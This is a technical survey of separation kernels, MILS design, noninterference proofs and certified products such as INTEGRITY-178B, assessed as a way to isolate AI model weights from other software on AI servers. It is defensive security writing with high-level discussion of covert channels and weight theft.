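# Separation Kernels and MILS Architectures as a Model for Hosts That Hold AI Model Weights

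## Background: what an AI host runs and why its size matters

A separation kernel is a very small operating-system core that divides one computer into isolated compartments, called partitions, and permits only the communication specified in its configuration. Multiple Independent Levels of Security (MILS) is the design method based on it. Aircraft and defence systems have used the two for about two decades, mostly so that software of different sensitivity or safety importance can share a processor. Companies that train large AI models have a similar problem. Their most valuable asset is the model's weights, a file of numbers, and the computers that use this file also run a great deal of software that doesn't need to read it. Whether a separation kernel could isolate the weights from that software depends first on what those computers run and who is trying to break into them.

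### Model weights

A neural network turns input into output by multiplying and adding with a long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the output is good. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), weights are worth stealing because they condense the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying for that work and without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. A thief also needs the architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into, but this is a much smaller secret, many more employees know it, and an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights.

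The size of the weight file is the number of weights times the bytes per weight. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a move from the 32- and 64-bit numbers of scientific computing to 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit ones. A terabyte (a trillion bytes) holds 500 billion weights at two bytes each, or a trillion at one byte each. The running example is a model with 1 terabyte of weights, which is realistic because RAND already put frontier models in the terabyte range in 2024 and expected them to grow.

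Grunewald and Brass Gershovich point out in IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that nobody can memorise a file this large or pass it on by word of mouth, and that it is harder to smuggle out unnoticed than an idea. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that an algorithmic insight can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. But the file's size gives only relative protection. Over an unrestricted link of one gigabit per second, an attacker could copy out the example model in a little over two hours.

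Encryption protects a model's weights on disk and on the network, but it cannot protect them in the same way during use, because the chip has to multiply the actual values. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats this plaintext as an attractive target for physical attack. Guo and Tomlinson explain that accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic, must often load the model's parameters from memory to produce each token (a word or part of one). A model in service therefore keeps its weights in memory continuously, and on an ordinary machine they are unencrypted there. With confidential computing, the hardware encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). The weights still have to be decrypted for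 use, but only inside the hardware's protected boundary.

### The layers of an AI host

An AI host is a server with ordinary processors, several accelerators and fast network cards. Its software is layered, and the lower layers can generally control the higher ones.

Firmware, the lowest layer of software, is code that manufacturers store in the machine's chips. One piece, the UEFI firmware, initialises the hardware and loads the operating system. Another runs on the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators restart, update and repair the server remotely. Neither needs access to the weights, but an attacker could use either to reach them, since firmware that controls the boot process can start a tampered operating system. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in management controllers, including ways to move from the controller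 into the host, and warn that a UEFI implant survives wiping the disk and reinstalling the system. Accelerators run firmware too. Part of NVIDIA's driver runs on a management processor inside the GPU, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs above the firmware. On AI servers it is usually Linux. Many hosts also run a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into several virtual machines. The kernel controls which program may use which memory, so it can read anything in the memory it manages. A hypervisor ordinarily has the same power over the memory of every virtual machine it runs.

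*Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, by the technology writer sk, reports about 42.6 million lines of source in a June 2026 test version of Linux, measured with four counting tools. About 32.4 million of those lines are code, and the rest are comments and blanks. The source had grown by roughly 563,000 lines since the previous release. No single server runs all of it. More than half is drivers, according to Leemhuis in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, and many of those load only when the matching hardware is present.

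An AI host cannot leave out the driver for its accelerators. The driver allocates their memory and submits work to them, and the part on the host runs with the kernel's full privileges. On a machine without confidential computing, it can read the weights. AMD's driver is the largest in Linux, at about 6.35 million lines by sk's count, although some of that is machine-generated tables of hardware registers.

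The next layer is the runtime libraries, such as NVIDIA's CUDA and AMD's ROCm, which turn a model's operations into instructions for the chip. A framework, of which PyTorch is the best known, then loads the weight file and runs or trains the model. These layers have no special privileges, but they run inside the process that holds the weights, and every library in a process can read that process's memory. Malicious code that enters through a library can therefore read the weights without breaking through the kernel. Guo and Tomlinson recall that in December 2022 attackers planted a malicious package, torchtriton, among PyTorch's dependencies.

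Research tools sit at the top of the software stack. Tools for fine-tuning and for mechanistic interpretability (the study of what a model's internal numbers compute) need the weights, while programs that score answers or plot results need only the model's output. The draft SL5 standard makes roughly this division. It places systems with direct access to weights in isolated parts of the network called Weight Enclaves and keeps experiments conducted by AI models outside them. The total amount of code is hard to estimate. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo writes of codebases of up to billions of lines at leading labs, but the figure links to an article about Google's single company-wide repository, which holds far more code than one server runs.

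### Memory protection and devices

Programs on a modern processor normally use virtual addresses rather than addressing physical memory directly. A circuit called the memory management unit looks up each address in a set of page tables, which list the blocks of physical memory the program may read, write or execute. If an address has no entry, the processor raises a fault and hands control to the kernel. Only code running in the processor's privileged mode can change the tables, so programs stay isolated from one another only if the kernel keeps the tables correct. A hypervisor isolates virtual machines in the same way, with a second set of tables beneath the first. A separation kernel uses the same hardware but, unlike a general-purpose kernel, does little else in privileged mode.

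Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device such as a network card or GPU read and write memory directly, bypassing the processor and its page tables. AI hosts use DMA heavily because moving terabytes through the processor would slow everything down. Guo and Tomlinson describe remote DMA between machines, which lets thousands of accelerators exchange their results during training. If DMA is unchecked, a compromised network card could copy out any page in the host's memory, and so could an uncompromised card whose driver gave it a wrong address.

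The remedy is the IOMMU, a unit between the devices and memory that checks every device request against its own tables. A kernel can use it to assign a network card to one partition and confine the card's reads and writes to that partition's memory. However, privileged software fills in the tables, so an attacker who controls that software also controls the IOMMU. The IOMMU also protects the host's memory, but weights in use are mostly in the accelerator's memory, where their protection depends on the accelerator's own controls. For that reason, Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to block reads from the host, under settings that the host cannot override even with full privileges.

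### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base of a security claim is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. For the claim that only the serving program can read the example model's terabyte of weights, the base on an ordinary Linux host contains the processor and accelerators, all their firmware, any hypervisor, the kernel with every driver it has loaded, and the libraries inside the serving program. The research tools are outside the base as long as everything below them works.

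A single flaw in the privileged code can expose the weights. Linux drivers ordinarily share an address space and privilege level with the rest of the kernel, so a flaw in a network driver can give an attacker the same access as a flaw in the memory manager. The attacker can then rewrite page tables to read the serving program's memory, or have the accelerator driver copy out the weights. Precautions in the layers above don't help, because the kernel enforces file permissions and container isolation, and it can read any encryption keys the serving program holds in memory.

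Attackers do find such mistakes before anyone else. A zero-day is a flaw that neither the vendor nor the security community has identified, so no patch exists. RAND gives prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million each, and cites an earlier RAND study in which the median time between an exploit developer finding a flaw and an outsider finding it was five years. Google's researchers have counted an average of 30 a year in actual use since 2014, which is a minimum because the count leaves out those nobody caught. States may hold many zero-days at once. RAND treats this as a different kind of threat because monitoring software and a few layers of defence may stop an intruder with two zero-days, but an intruder with fifty can defeat each layer in turn, including the monitoring.

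The size of a host's security-critical code determines whether people can check it. For defence against capable states, RAND recommends cutting that code down until staff can comprehensively review, harden and test what remains, often by hand. Nobody can do that with a general-purpose kernel of many million lines. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) reports such a cut on far smaller devices. Moving the neural-network library out of the protected region reduced the trusted code from 34,865 lines to 1,523, and the trusted code then stayed the same whichever model or library the device ran. Lines of code are still a crude proxy for flaws, because an old, heavily tested line is likely to be safer than one written last week, and much of a kernel is out of an attacker's reach on any given machine.

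### The attacker

How small and sound the base must be depends on who attacks it. RAND sorts defences into five security levels by the strongest operation each level should withstand.

| Level | Attacks the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
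| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level groups, which can mount more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority |

From SL3 up, RAND requires any code that handles the weights to be minimal, offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible, which is similar to the MILS approach. At SL4, RAND no longer accepts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points and wants the key security assumptions built into hardware. This is hard for a separation kernel to meet because it is software, though it relies on hardware to enforce its tables.

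In the 2026 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 adversary as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It can also use a state's infrastructure and the access that state has built up over decades. Such an attacker can bribe insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery and listen for electromagnetic leaks, so an isolated partition addresses only part of the threat. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* likewise finds that current best practice at frontier labs falls short of it. Experts also disagree about what would suffice. Some of those RAND interviewed thought its SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

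Four positions compete on how to protect the weights on a host under these conditions:

- **Certified separation kernels:** partition the host with products that evaluators have already examined for defence and aviation.
- **Small proved cores:** put the isolation in a kernel or hypervisor component small enough for a machine-checked mathematical proof that its code does what its specification requires.
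- **Separate machines:** run weight-handling code and research software on different computers, so that no shared kernel or processor stands between them.
- **Accelerators that protect themselves:** have the chip decrypt the weights internally and refuse the host access, so that a compromised host cannot read them.

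## The case for separation kernels: how the MILS design works

Certified separation kernels and small proved cores both come from one idea about what a kernel should do. Around 1980, designers of secure military computers were putting all their security-critical code into a single "security kernel", which they hoped to prove correct. John Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) argued that these proofs were so hard because designers had given the kernel the wrong role.

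### Why security kernels were hard to verify

A military security kernel enforced one policy across the whole machine, usually that information may flow from a lower classification to a higher one but never back. Ordinary system functions don't fit such a policy. Rushby's example is the spooler, the program that queues jobs for a printer. It has to read files of every classification, so it runs at the highest level. After printing, it has to delete files that belong to lower levels, but deleting counts as writing downward, which the kernel forbids. Designers therefore made the spooler a "trusted process", exempt from the rule, and did the same for backup programs and parts of the network software. As a result, a proof about the kernel was no longer enough to show that the system was secure. Someone also had to verify every exempt program, and nobody had defined what those programs ought to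 satisfy.

The ACCAT Guard was a worse case. It passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one, and a human officer had to approve every message sent to the less classified one. Its builders put it on a kernel that forbade downward flow, so all the sensitive traffic went through exempt processes built to get around the kernel. Verifying those processes took far more effort than the builders had planned. In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (1984), Rushby added that security kernels tend to be large, complex and unstructured.

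Rushby's alternative starts from separate machines. Suppose that each user has a private computer with a dedicated line to a shared file server, and that no line joins one user's computer to another's. Only the file server needs to be trusted to keep classifications apart. It runs a single program, whose duties someone can write down and check. A print server can be added the same way, with its own rules, such as printing the right classification on each job and never mixing two jobs. If it needs old spool files deleted, the file server can provide that specific service to it without making an exception to a general rule. Security comes partly from the physical separation of the machines and partly from a few trusted programs.

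Giving every function its own machine was often too expensive, so Rushby proposed a kernel, which he called a separation kernel, that imitates the separate machines on one processor. Software in each component should be unable to tell the shared machine from a private one with known communication lines to the other components. The kernel contains no classification levels or other system-wide policy, and trusted components need no special privileges from it. It resembles a hypervisor, except that its virtual machines need not be exact copies of the hardware and it must provide channels between some of them.

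In this argument, separate machines are the standard, which a separation kernel imitates at lower cost. A company that can afford separate machines therefore needs another reason to prefer a separation kernel.

### From configuration to a running system

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern, England, built the Secure User Environment (SUE), the kernel that Rushby described in 1981. It ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and used about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. Later kernels are larger, but *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (Zhao, Sanán et al., 2017) compared twenty implementations and found that every published code size was under 10,000 lines, a tiny fraction of the size of Linux. The kernels stay this small because file systems, network software and most device drivers run inside partitions.

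Many of the commercial kernels, including INTEGRITY-178B and PikeOS, run on aircraft, where the usual interface is ARINC 653. This standard, which an airline engineering committee first adopted in 1996, defines the services that the operating system offers to applications. It supports integrated modular avionics, in which several aircraft functions share a processor instead of each having its own computer. SAE International's *Avionics Application Software Standard Interface, Part 0, Overview of ARINC 653* (2025) is the current guide to the standard's parts.

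A partitioned system's configuration is fixed before the machine runs. An engineer called the integrator writes tables that list every partition with its memory, devices, communication ports and processor time. The kernel reads these tables at startup, and no program in a partition can change them. Tverdyshev, Blasum and colleagues (2013) point out in *MILS Architecture* that the tables set an outer bound on what the system can do, so an analyst can assume that an attacker will use everything the tables permit. The drawback is rigidity, since adding a channel means changing the configuration.

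The kernel uses the tables to set up page tables that let each partition reach only its own memory and its ports. SUE did this simply, with a fixed area of physical memory for each partition and one for itself.

The kernel isolates devices in a similar way. A program controls a device by writing to the device's registers, which on many machines appear as memory addresses. The kernel can therefore map a network card's registers into one partition and leave the driver there. When the card raises an interrupt (a signal that it needs attention), the kernel just passes it on to that partition. Direct memory access bypasses the page tables, so SUE's designers banned it, but an AI host can't do without it. Tverdyshev and colleagues count a device's driver as part of the trusted core if no IOMMU restricts the device.

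Partitions communicate through ports. The sending partition can write to a port, the receiving partition can only read it, and the kernel connects the two if the configuration lists the channel. ARINC's *Avionics Application Software Standard Interface, Part 1* (2005) defines two kinds of port. A sampling port holds only the latest message, which suits sensor readings that soon go out of date. A queuing port stores messages in order until the receiver takes them. *Separation and Integration in MILS* (Rushby, 2008) explains how this difference affects security. If no message may be lost, either the two sides have to run in step or the receiver needs a way to signal the sender to wait. That signal is a channel in the reverse direction, which also has to be controlled.

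Processor time also follows a fixed plan. In an example from Tverdyshev and colleagues, a partition gets 20 milliseconds in every 100. ARINC 653 repeats such a cycle indefinitely, and within a partition's slot the most urgent task runs first. On an aircraft, fixed slots keep a runaway entertainment program from using up the time that flight software needs. A partition free to choose when it gives up the processor could also leak secrets by using that choice to signal a 0 or a 1. Fixed slots remove the choice, but they can leave the processor idle while another partition has work waiting. Rushby suggests a compromise in which partitions of similar sensitivity share a fixed slot and divide it as needed.

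At the end of a slot, the kernel saves the outgoing partition's processor registers and loads those of the next one. It also has to remove other traces, most importantly those in the caches, small fast memories that keep copies of recently used data. Tverdyshev and colleagues describe kernels that clear registers and caches as the configuration requires. Clearing a cache slows the next partition, which has to fetch its data again. Clearing also works only between partitions that take turns, and on a multicore processor two partitions can run at the same time and share a cache. Early versions of ARINC 653 Part 1 assumed a single core, and SAE International's *Avionics Application Software Standard Interface Part 1 Required Services* (2019) added services for multicore processors.

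If something fails, the damage should stay inside one partition. ARINC 653 provides a health monitor that sorts errors by whether they affect one process, one partition or the whole module. The integrator chooses the responses in advance. After a serious error in a partition, for example, the kernel can stop or restart that partition while the others keep their memory and time slots.

ARINC 653 began as a safety standard. According to Tverdyshev and colleagues, integrated modular avionics accounts for random hardware faults and unintentional design errors, but not deliberate attack. The same partitions can contain both crashes and intruders, but evidence that they contain crashes doesn't show that they will contain an intruder who is trying to escape.

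### Noninterference

Proving that a kernel separates its partitions requires an exact definition of separation. The usual technique in 1981 labelled each variable with the partition it belonged to and checked that each partition's operations touched only its own variables. This technique could not verify the simplest thing a separation kernel does, which is switching between partitions. A switch is plainly secure, but it has to touch both partitions' variables because it saves one partition's registers and loads the other's.

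Rushby proposed comparing each partition's view of the shared machine with an imaginary private machine. An operation for one partition must have the same effect in that partition's view as it would have had on its private machine, and must not change any other partition's view. Further conditions cover devices and interrupts. These conditions describe complete isolation, so Rushby handled permitted channels by "cutting" them on paper. If partition A writes to a shared object that B reads, he replaced it with two unconnected objects, one for each partition. If A and B are then fully isolated, the shared object must have been their only channel. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) reports that others later found a subtle flaw in the cutting argument, though the method for proving complete isolation survived with minor corrections.

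The 1992 report instead uses noninterference, a definition that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. It treats the computer as a machine that moves from state to state. Each action *a* belongs to one partition, written dom(*a*), and returns an output. A policy lists which partitions may influence which others. The notation *u* → *v* means that *u* may influence *v*, and every partition may influence itself. Let α be any sequence of actions from the starting state *s*₀, and let run(*s*₀, α) be the state it leads to. The function purge(α, *v*) deletes from α every action by a partition that may not influence *v*. The system is secure if, for every sequence α and every next action *a*,

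output(run(*s*₀, α), *a*) = output(run(*s*₀, purge(α, dom(*a*))), *a*).

Whatever a partition does next, it must get the same result as if the partitions that are not allowed to influence it had never acted.

For example, an AI host might have three partitions. W holds the weights and answers prompts, G is a guard, and R runs research tools that need only the answers. The policy allows W → G and G → R, but not W → R. W writes an answer to its port, G checks and forwards it, and R reads it. The designer wants this behaviour, but the system is insecure under the definition above. Because W may not influence R, purging deletes W's action and keeps G's. G then has nothing to forward and R reads an empty port, so R's output differs from its output in the original run. Adding W → R to the policy would make the system pass, but it would also permit W to copy the weights directly to R.

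The definition makes sense only for transitive policies, in which W → G and G → R together imply W → R. Rushby proved that these are exactly the policies a hierarchy of classification levels can express. A guard needs an intransitive policy, so Rushby adopted a definition by Haigh and Young that deletes fewer actions. Its function, ipurge, finds what may influence R by going through the sequence backwards, starting with a set that contains only R. If an action belongs to a partition that may influence any partition already in the set, ipurge keeps the action and adds its partition to the set. Otherwise it deletes the action. The security condition stays the same, except that ipurge replaces purge.

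Suppose again that W writes and G then forwards. In the backward pass, G enters the set because G → R, and then W enters because W → G. Both actions stay, so the system passes. Now suppose that W writes a second time after G has finished. When the backward pass reaches that write, the set contains only R, which W may not influence directly, so ipurge deletes the write. R's next action must therefore have the same result whether or not the second write happened, because W may affect R only through a later action by G. If the kernel mistakenly mapped a page of W's memory into R, R could read the new data and the system would fail.

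Nobody can try every sequence of actions, so Rushby reduced the definition to conditions on single steps. An action's output may depend only on what its own partition can observe. If a partition is not allowed to influence *u*, its actions must not change anything *u* can observe. When an action changes something *u* can observe, the new value may depend only on what *u* and the acting partition could already observe. Rushby proved that these conditions guarantee security for intransitive policies, and checked the proof by computer. They also lead to a rule that the policy must contain *u* → *v* whenever *u* can write a memory location that *v* can read. A kernel can apply that rule directly to its page tables, as long as reading and writing have no other effects.

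The definition based on ipurge accepts some systems with flows that violate the intent of an intransitive policy. Stricter definitions now exist, and one of them exactly matches Rushby's step-by-step conditions, so proofs that use those conditions remain useful. The seL4 kernel has a machine-checked theorem about intransitive noninterference. *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2017) applies the same approach to ARINC 653 and reports six covert channels in the standard and in kernels that follow it.

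A proof of noninterference covers only the states and outputs in the model. If the model has no clock, R's output doesn't include how long a memory read took. A program in W could then empty a shared cache to signal a 1 and leave it alone to signal a 0. R could recover the bits by timing its own reads, and this wouldn't contradict the theorem. Rushby described this channel in 2008 as having fairly high bandwidth, and named processor temperature and power states as other channels.

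### Boxes and arrows first, hardware second

MILS is a way of designing whole systems around a separation kernel. In *High-Assurance Security/Safety on HPEC Systems*, Vanfleet, a security analyst at the US National Security Agency, and Beckwith (2004) described its purpose as drastically reducing the amount of security-critical code and examining the rest much more closely. Military programmes adopted MILS early, and Rushby (2008) lists the F-22 and F-35 fighters among them in *MILS and the Central Role of Policy Architecture In High Assurance Security*.

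MILS design has two levels. At the policy level, the designer draws components as boxes and permitted flows as one-way arrows, treating each box as a separate computer and adding boxes freely. Any flow without an arrow is forbidden, and these prohibitions matter as much as the permitted flows. The designer tries to make the trusted boxes as simple as possible, even if that means having more of them. Two trusted functions should go in separate boxes, because two short arguments about simple programs are more convincing than one long argument about a program that does both jobs.

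At the resource-sharing level, designers decide which boxes share hardware, and how. Some boxes can stay on separate machines. Others can take turns on one machine if someone wipes it between uses. Encryption can separate data that is only stored or moved, but it is little use for data that programs must compute on. If every program is available in advance, code analysis may show that no forbidden flow exists. A separation kernel is for the remaining case, where boxes share a processor and some of their software is unknown or untrusted.

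The choice of hardware can force changes to the drawing. For example, an arrow might run from an unclassified box to a secret one. If both boxes are partitions on one processor, the kernel can guarantee that data flows only one way. If they are separate machines connected by a cable, the network hardware and drivers at both ends could carry data back. The designer then has to trust those parts or add a data diode, a device that physically allows signals in only one direction.

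Whatever enforces the arrows has to meet four requirements, which MILS engineers abbreviate as NEAT:

- **Non-bypassable:** no path goes around the enforcement. A network card that can read all of memory without an IOMMU breaks this requirement.
- **Evaluatable:** the enforcing code is small and simple enough that a proof of its correctness is practical and affordable.
- **Always invoked:** the check happens on every access, as when the memory management unit checks each address.
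- **Tamperproof:** nobody can change the enforcing code or its configuration without authorisation.

Tverdyshev and colleagues note that the last three properties closely match requirements that a 1972 study set for secure systems. All four are easier to state than to prove. According to a survey by Zhao and colleagues, verifiers usually prove more specific properties instead, such as data separation, processor-time separation and control of information flow.

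### The encryption controller

Rushby's standard example is a device that sits between a computer and a public network and encrypts what the computer sends. Each packet has a header that gives its destination and a body that holds the data. The device must encrypt the body but leave the header readable, because the network's switches use it to route the packet. The security policy is that unencrypted data must never reach the network.

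If an engineer writes this as one ordinary program, everything on the processor has to be trusted. A hidden path anywhere in the program, the network software or the operating system could carry data past the encryption. An evaluator must then show that an entire operating system is correct just to confirm one simple rule.

The MILS design divides the device into four boxes. The red box receives packets from the computer and splits them, sending the bodies to the crypto box, which encrypts them, and the headers to the bypass, which acts as the guard. The black box receives the encrypted bodies from crypto and the headers from the bypass, puts them back together, and transmits them. Arrows show these flows, and no arrow runs directly from red to black.

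Red and black contain most of the code, including complete network software and perhaps ordinary operating systems, but neither has to be trusted. Even if an attacker controls both, red can't write into black's memory, because the kernel has given it no access. If red sends raw data to the bypass, the bypass rejects anything that doesn't look like a legitimate header. Red could still hide data in headers that look legitimate, for example through the order in which it picks destinations. To limit this, the bypass can allow only a low rate of traffic. It can also pass on just the destination and other essentials, so that black builds a new header and red has fewer fields in which to hide data. Some leakage remains possible, so Rushby's final policy for the device is that "very little" of the data may appear unencrypted in the output.

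The arrow from bypass to black must give black access to only one port. If black could read all of the bypass's memory, it could read red's data before the bypass had checked it. The boxes also need to signal when they are ready for more data, which adds a reverse arrow beside each of the four. These reverse arrows must be strictly one-way. If the signal path from black back to red could also carry data forward, red could use it to get around the checks.

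Rushby suggests making the crypto box a separate device and running the rest on one processor under a separation kernel. Red, black and bypass each get a partition. A fourth partition holds the driver for the crypto device, and the kernel gives that partition the device's registers and interrupts. The drivers for the two networks stay inside red and black. The trusted software consists of the kernel, the bypass, the crypto driver and small runtime libraries. The processor and the crypto device must also work correctly.

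### What the kernel leaves to the trusted components

The claim for MILS is that information moves only along the arrows, whatever software runs in the untrusted partitions, even software written to attack the kernel. Any security argument that holds for separate machines joined by those arrows would then also hold on the shared processor. This would let evaluators examine components one at a time. They normally insist on evaluating whole systems because the worst failures tend to come from interactions that nobody foresaw, and MILS rules out every interaction that isn't in the drawing. In 2008 this was still partly a plan. Rushby left much of the mathematics to later reports and noted that the Common Criteria did not authorize evaluating components this way.

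The claim covers the arrows and nothing inside the boxes. Tverdyshev and colleagues point out that if the configuration lets a partition fetch web pages, the kernel won't stop a virus that arrives in one. Even a perfect kernel would not keep the encryption controller secure if the bypass accepted any 20 bytes as a header, or if the crypto box used a predictable key. Someone has to show separately that each trusted component's code satisfies its own rule, and that the rules together imply the policy for the whole device. Rushby thought a careful informal argument could support this up to about EAL4 or EAL5 of the Common Criteria's seven levels. Higher levels need formal proof, which he expected to be challenging even for the controller's four boxes.

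The AI host with partitions W, G and R has the same limit. W contains the serving program's libraries, and malicious code in any of them could encode pieces of the weights in W's answers. The kernel would deliver those answers to G as the policy allows, and G would have to distinguish them from ordinary answers.

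## The case for certified products: INTEGRITY-178B and PikeOS

The case for MILS depends on the kernel enforcing its configuration correctly. Supporters of certified products say that outside experts have already checked this for kernels on the market. The two best-documented are INTEGRITY-178B, from the US company Green Hills Software, and PikeOS, from the German company SYSGO. An AI company could buy one of them instead of repeating the checks. The evidence comes from Common Criteria security evaluations and from DO-178C, the standard for airborne software.

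### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The Common Criteria are an international standard for judging vendors' security claims about their products. The vendor first writes a security target, which defines the product under examination, the threats it should counter, the functions that counter them, and the vendor's assumptions about the product's surroundings. Evaluators judge the product against this document alone, so a vendor could make the evaluation easy by claiming little. A protection profile guards against this by setting requirements for a whole class of products. A government or industry group writes the profile, and a vendor can commit to meeting it in the security target.

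The vendor pays a commercial laboratory to do the evaluation, and a national body supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. In the United States this body is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA and NIST founded. In Germany it is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, measures how much evidence the vendor supplies and how closely the evaluators examine the product, not how much protection the product offers, which depends on the security target. In version 3.1 of the standard, the three levels that matter most here differ as follows.

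| Level | Design evidence | Source code | Attacker assumed in the vulnerability analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL3 | Prose description of the interfaces and main subsystems | Not required | Basic |
| EAL5 | Semiformal description down to individual modules | Evaluators check a sample against the design | Moderate |
| EAL6 | As EAL5, plus a formal model of the security policy and a case that the internals are as simple as possible | Vendor matches all of it to the design | High |

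A semiformal description uses a notation with restricted syntax and defined meaning, such as a state diagram. A formal description is also based on mathematics, which makes proofs possible. A plus sign, as in EAL5+, means the vendor has added requirements beyond those of the level.

The vulnerability analysis is the part of an evaluation most like a real attack. The evaluators look for possible weaknesses, work out how an attacker could exploit them, and try the plausible attacks on the running product. Following their manual, the Common Methodology, they score each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. To pass the highest component, AVA_VAN.5, a product must have no practical attack that scores below 25. An attack that needs more than six months of work (19 points) and experts in several fields (8 points) scores 27, so a product open to it can still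 pass. The SL5 adversary has far greater resources than the "high" attacker defined in the Common Criteria.

The certificate covers only the evaluated configuration, which is the exact version, hardware and settings that the laboratory examined.

### INTEGRITY-178B

The United States once had a protection profile for separation kernels, which the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate published in 2007 as the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (SKPP). *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*, by Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, later explained the main decisions behind it and listed errors found since its publication.

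Green Hills took INTEGRITY-178B through an SKPP evaluation twice. NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) covers the first, and a NIAP report of the same title (2011) covers the second, which was of a newer version. Programs could create tasks while running in the newer version, and the kernel gained the features that file systems and network software need to run outside it, according to Green Hills Software's *INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel Security Target* (2010). Both evaluations used the same hardware, one model of plug-in card with a PowerPC 750CXe, a single-core embedded processor.

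NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) gives the product's rating as "EAL 6+, High Robustness", but in the validation report of the same date, the laboratory found that the product technically satisfies no EAL. The SKPP replaces many standard requirements with its own, so the resulting package matches none of the seven levels, and "EAL6+" is only an approximate label for it.

Green Hills Software's *INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel Security Target* (2008) describes how the company worked with the avionics maker Rockwell Collins to build a formal model of the kernel's security policy. Green Hills also specified the kernel's interface formally and argued that the specification agrees with the model. The high-level and low-level designs below the interface are semiformal, and the kernel itself is mostly C with some assembly code. The formal work therefore supports the claim that the kernel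 will enforce the policy if it behaves as specified. The evidence that the C code behaves as specified comes largely from review and testing, and supporters of small proved cores want to replace that evidence with proof.

Green Hills' automated tests run every instruction in the kernel and exercise every decision branch. The laboratory reran the whole suite and inspected the test code. Most of the tests it added checked that the configuration tools wouldn't lead an integrator into a mistake. An NSA team then attacked the kernel, using the laboratory's results and some tools of its own, and concluded that the kernel resists attackers with high attack potential.

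The NSA test is unusual evidence, because few organisations know more about breaking into computers. But NIAP described it in a single paragraph in each report and didn't give the size of the team or the attacks it tried. Both times, the NSA finished about four months after the laboratory did, while an SL5 operation could spend years on an attack.

Green Hills also had to search systematically for covert channels and estimate the worst-case capacity of each. In 2008 NIAP's validators wrote that the kernel can eliminate most of these channels and slow the rest to any rate the customer chooses, with some loss of performance. A customer needs the company's covert-channel analysis to choose the right settings, but Green Hills doesn't normally supply it with the product.

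NIAP described the same card differently in its two reports. In 2008 the validators wrote that the card's security did not depend on other devices on the PCI bus, which connects the card to the rest of the machine. In 2011 they wrote that users might have to trust some of those devices because of how the PCI hardware works. PCI devices can use DMA, which would explain the change. The 2011 validators also noted that the processor's level-2 cache is switched off in the evaluated configuration, partly to prevent its use as a covert channel. They warned that switching it on could seriously affect security, but an AI host needs its caches as well as DMA.

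The security target assumes that the environment provides physical protection in proportion to the value of the data, trustworthy staff, and a trained person to write the configuration. It also assumes that programs with access to valuable data are trustworthy enough to outweigh the risk that they will use any remaining covert channels. The last assumption is hard to meet on the example AI host, where someone would have to vouch for every third-party library in partition W. NIAP therefore certified something weaker than the MILS claim that information follows the arrows whatever software runs in a partition.

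### Why the United States retired its profile

NIAP stopped using the SKPP in 2011. The sec-certs database entry for the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* gives 1 September 2011 as its archive date. In its announcement, NIAP cited problems with maintaining assurance, scalability, cost and complexity on complex commodity platforms. The decision was based on research by the NSA's vulnerability analysts, whose supporting papers include "Separation Kernels on Commodity Workstations".

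The official objection was thus to using the profile on ordinary computers, and an AI server is considerably more complicated than a 2011 workstation. SYSGO spokesman Markus Jastroch gave a related explanation in Avionics International's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020). He said that NIAP considers protection profiles inadequate at EAL5 and above because of the role the deployment environment plays at those levels. He also argued that the SKPP and high EALs are not enough for cybersecurity. SYSGO competes with Green Hills, but its own product has since earned a high EAL, so the company was not simply dismissing a standard it couldn't meet.

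No new US profile for separation kernels followed. The closest is NIAP's *Protection Profile for Virtualization* (2025), which covers hypervisors and first appeared in 2016. It isn't equivalent, because NIAP's newer profiles generally require a search of public sources for known flaws rather than formal models and an NSA attack team.

Cross-domain systems, which pass data between networks of different classification, come under a separate NSA programme called Raise the Bar. It calls for filters that are redundant, independently implemented, always invoked and non-bypassable. The last two properties are also NEAT requirements. Laboratories test the complete system, including its guards. A separation kernel can be one component of an approved system, but certifying the kernel alone is not enough for approval.

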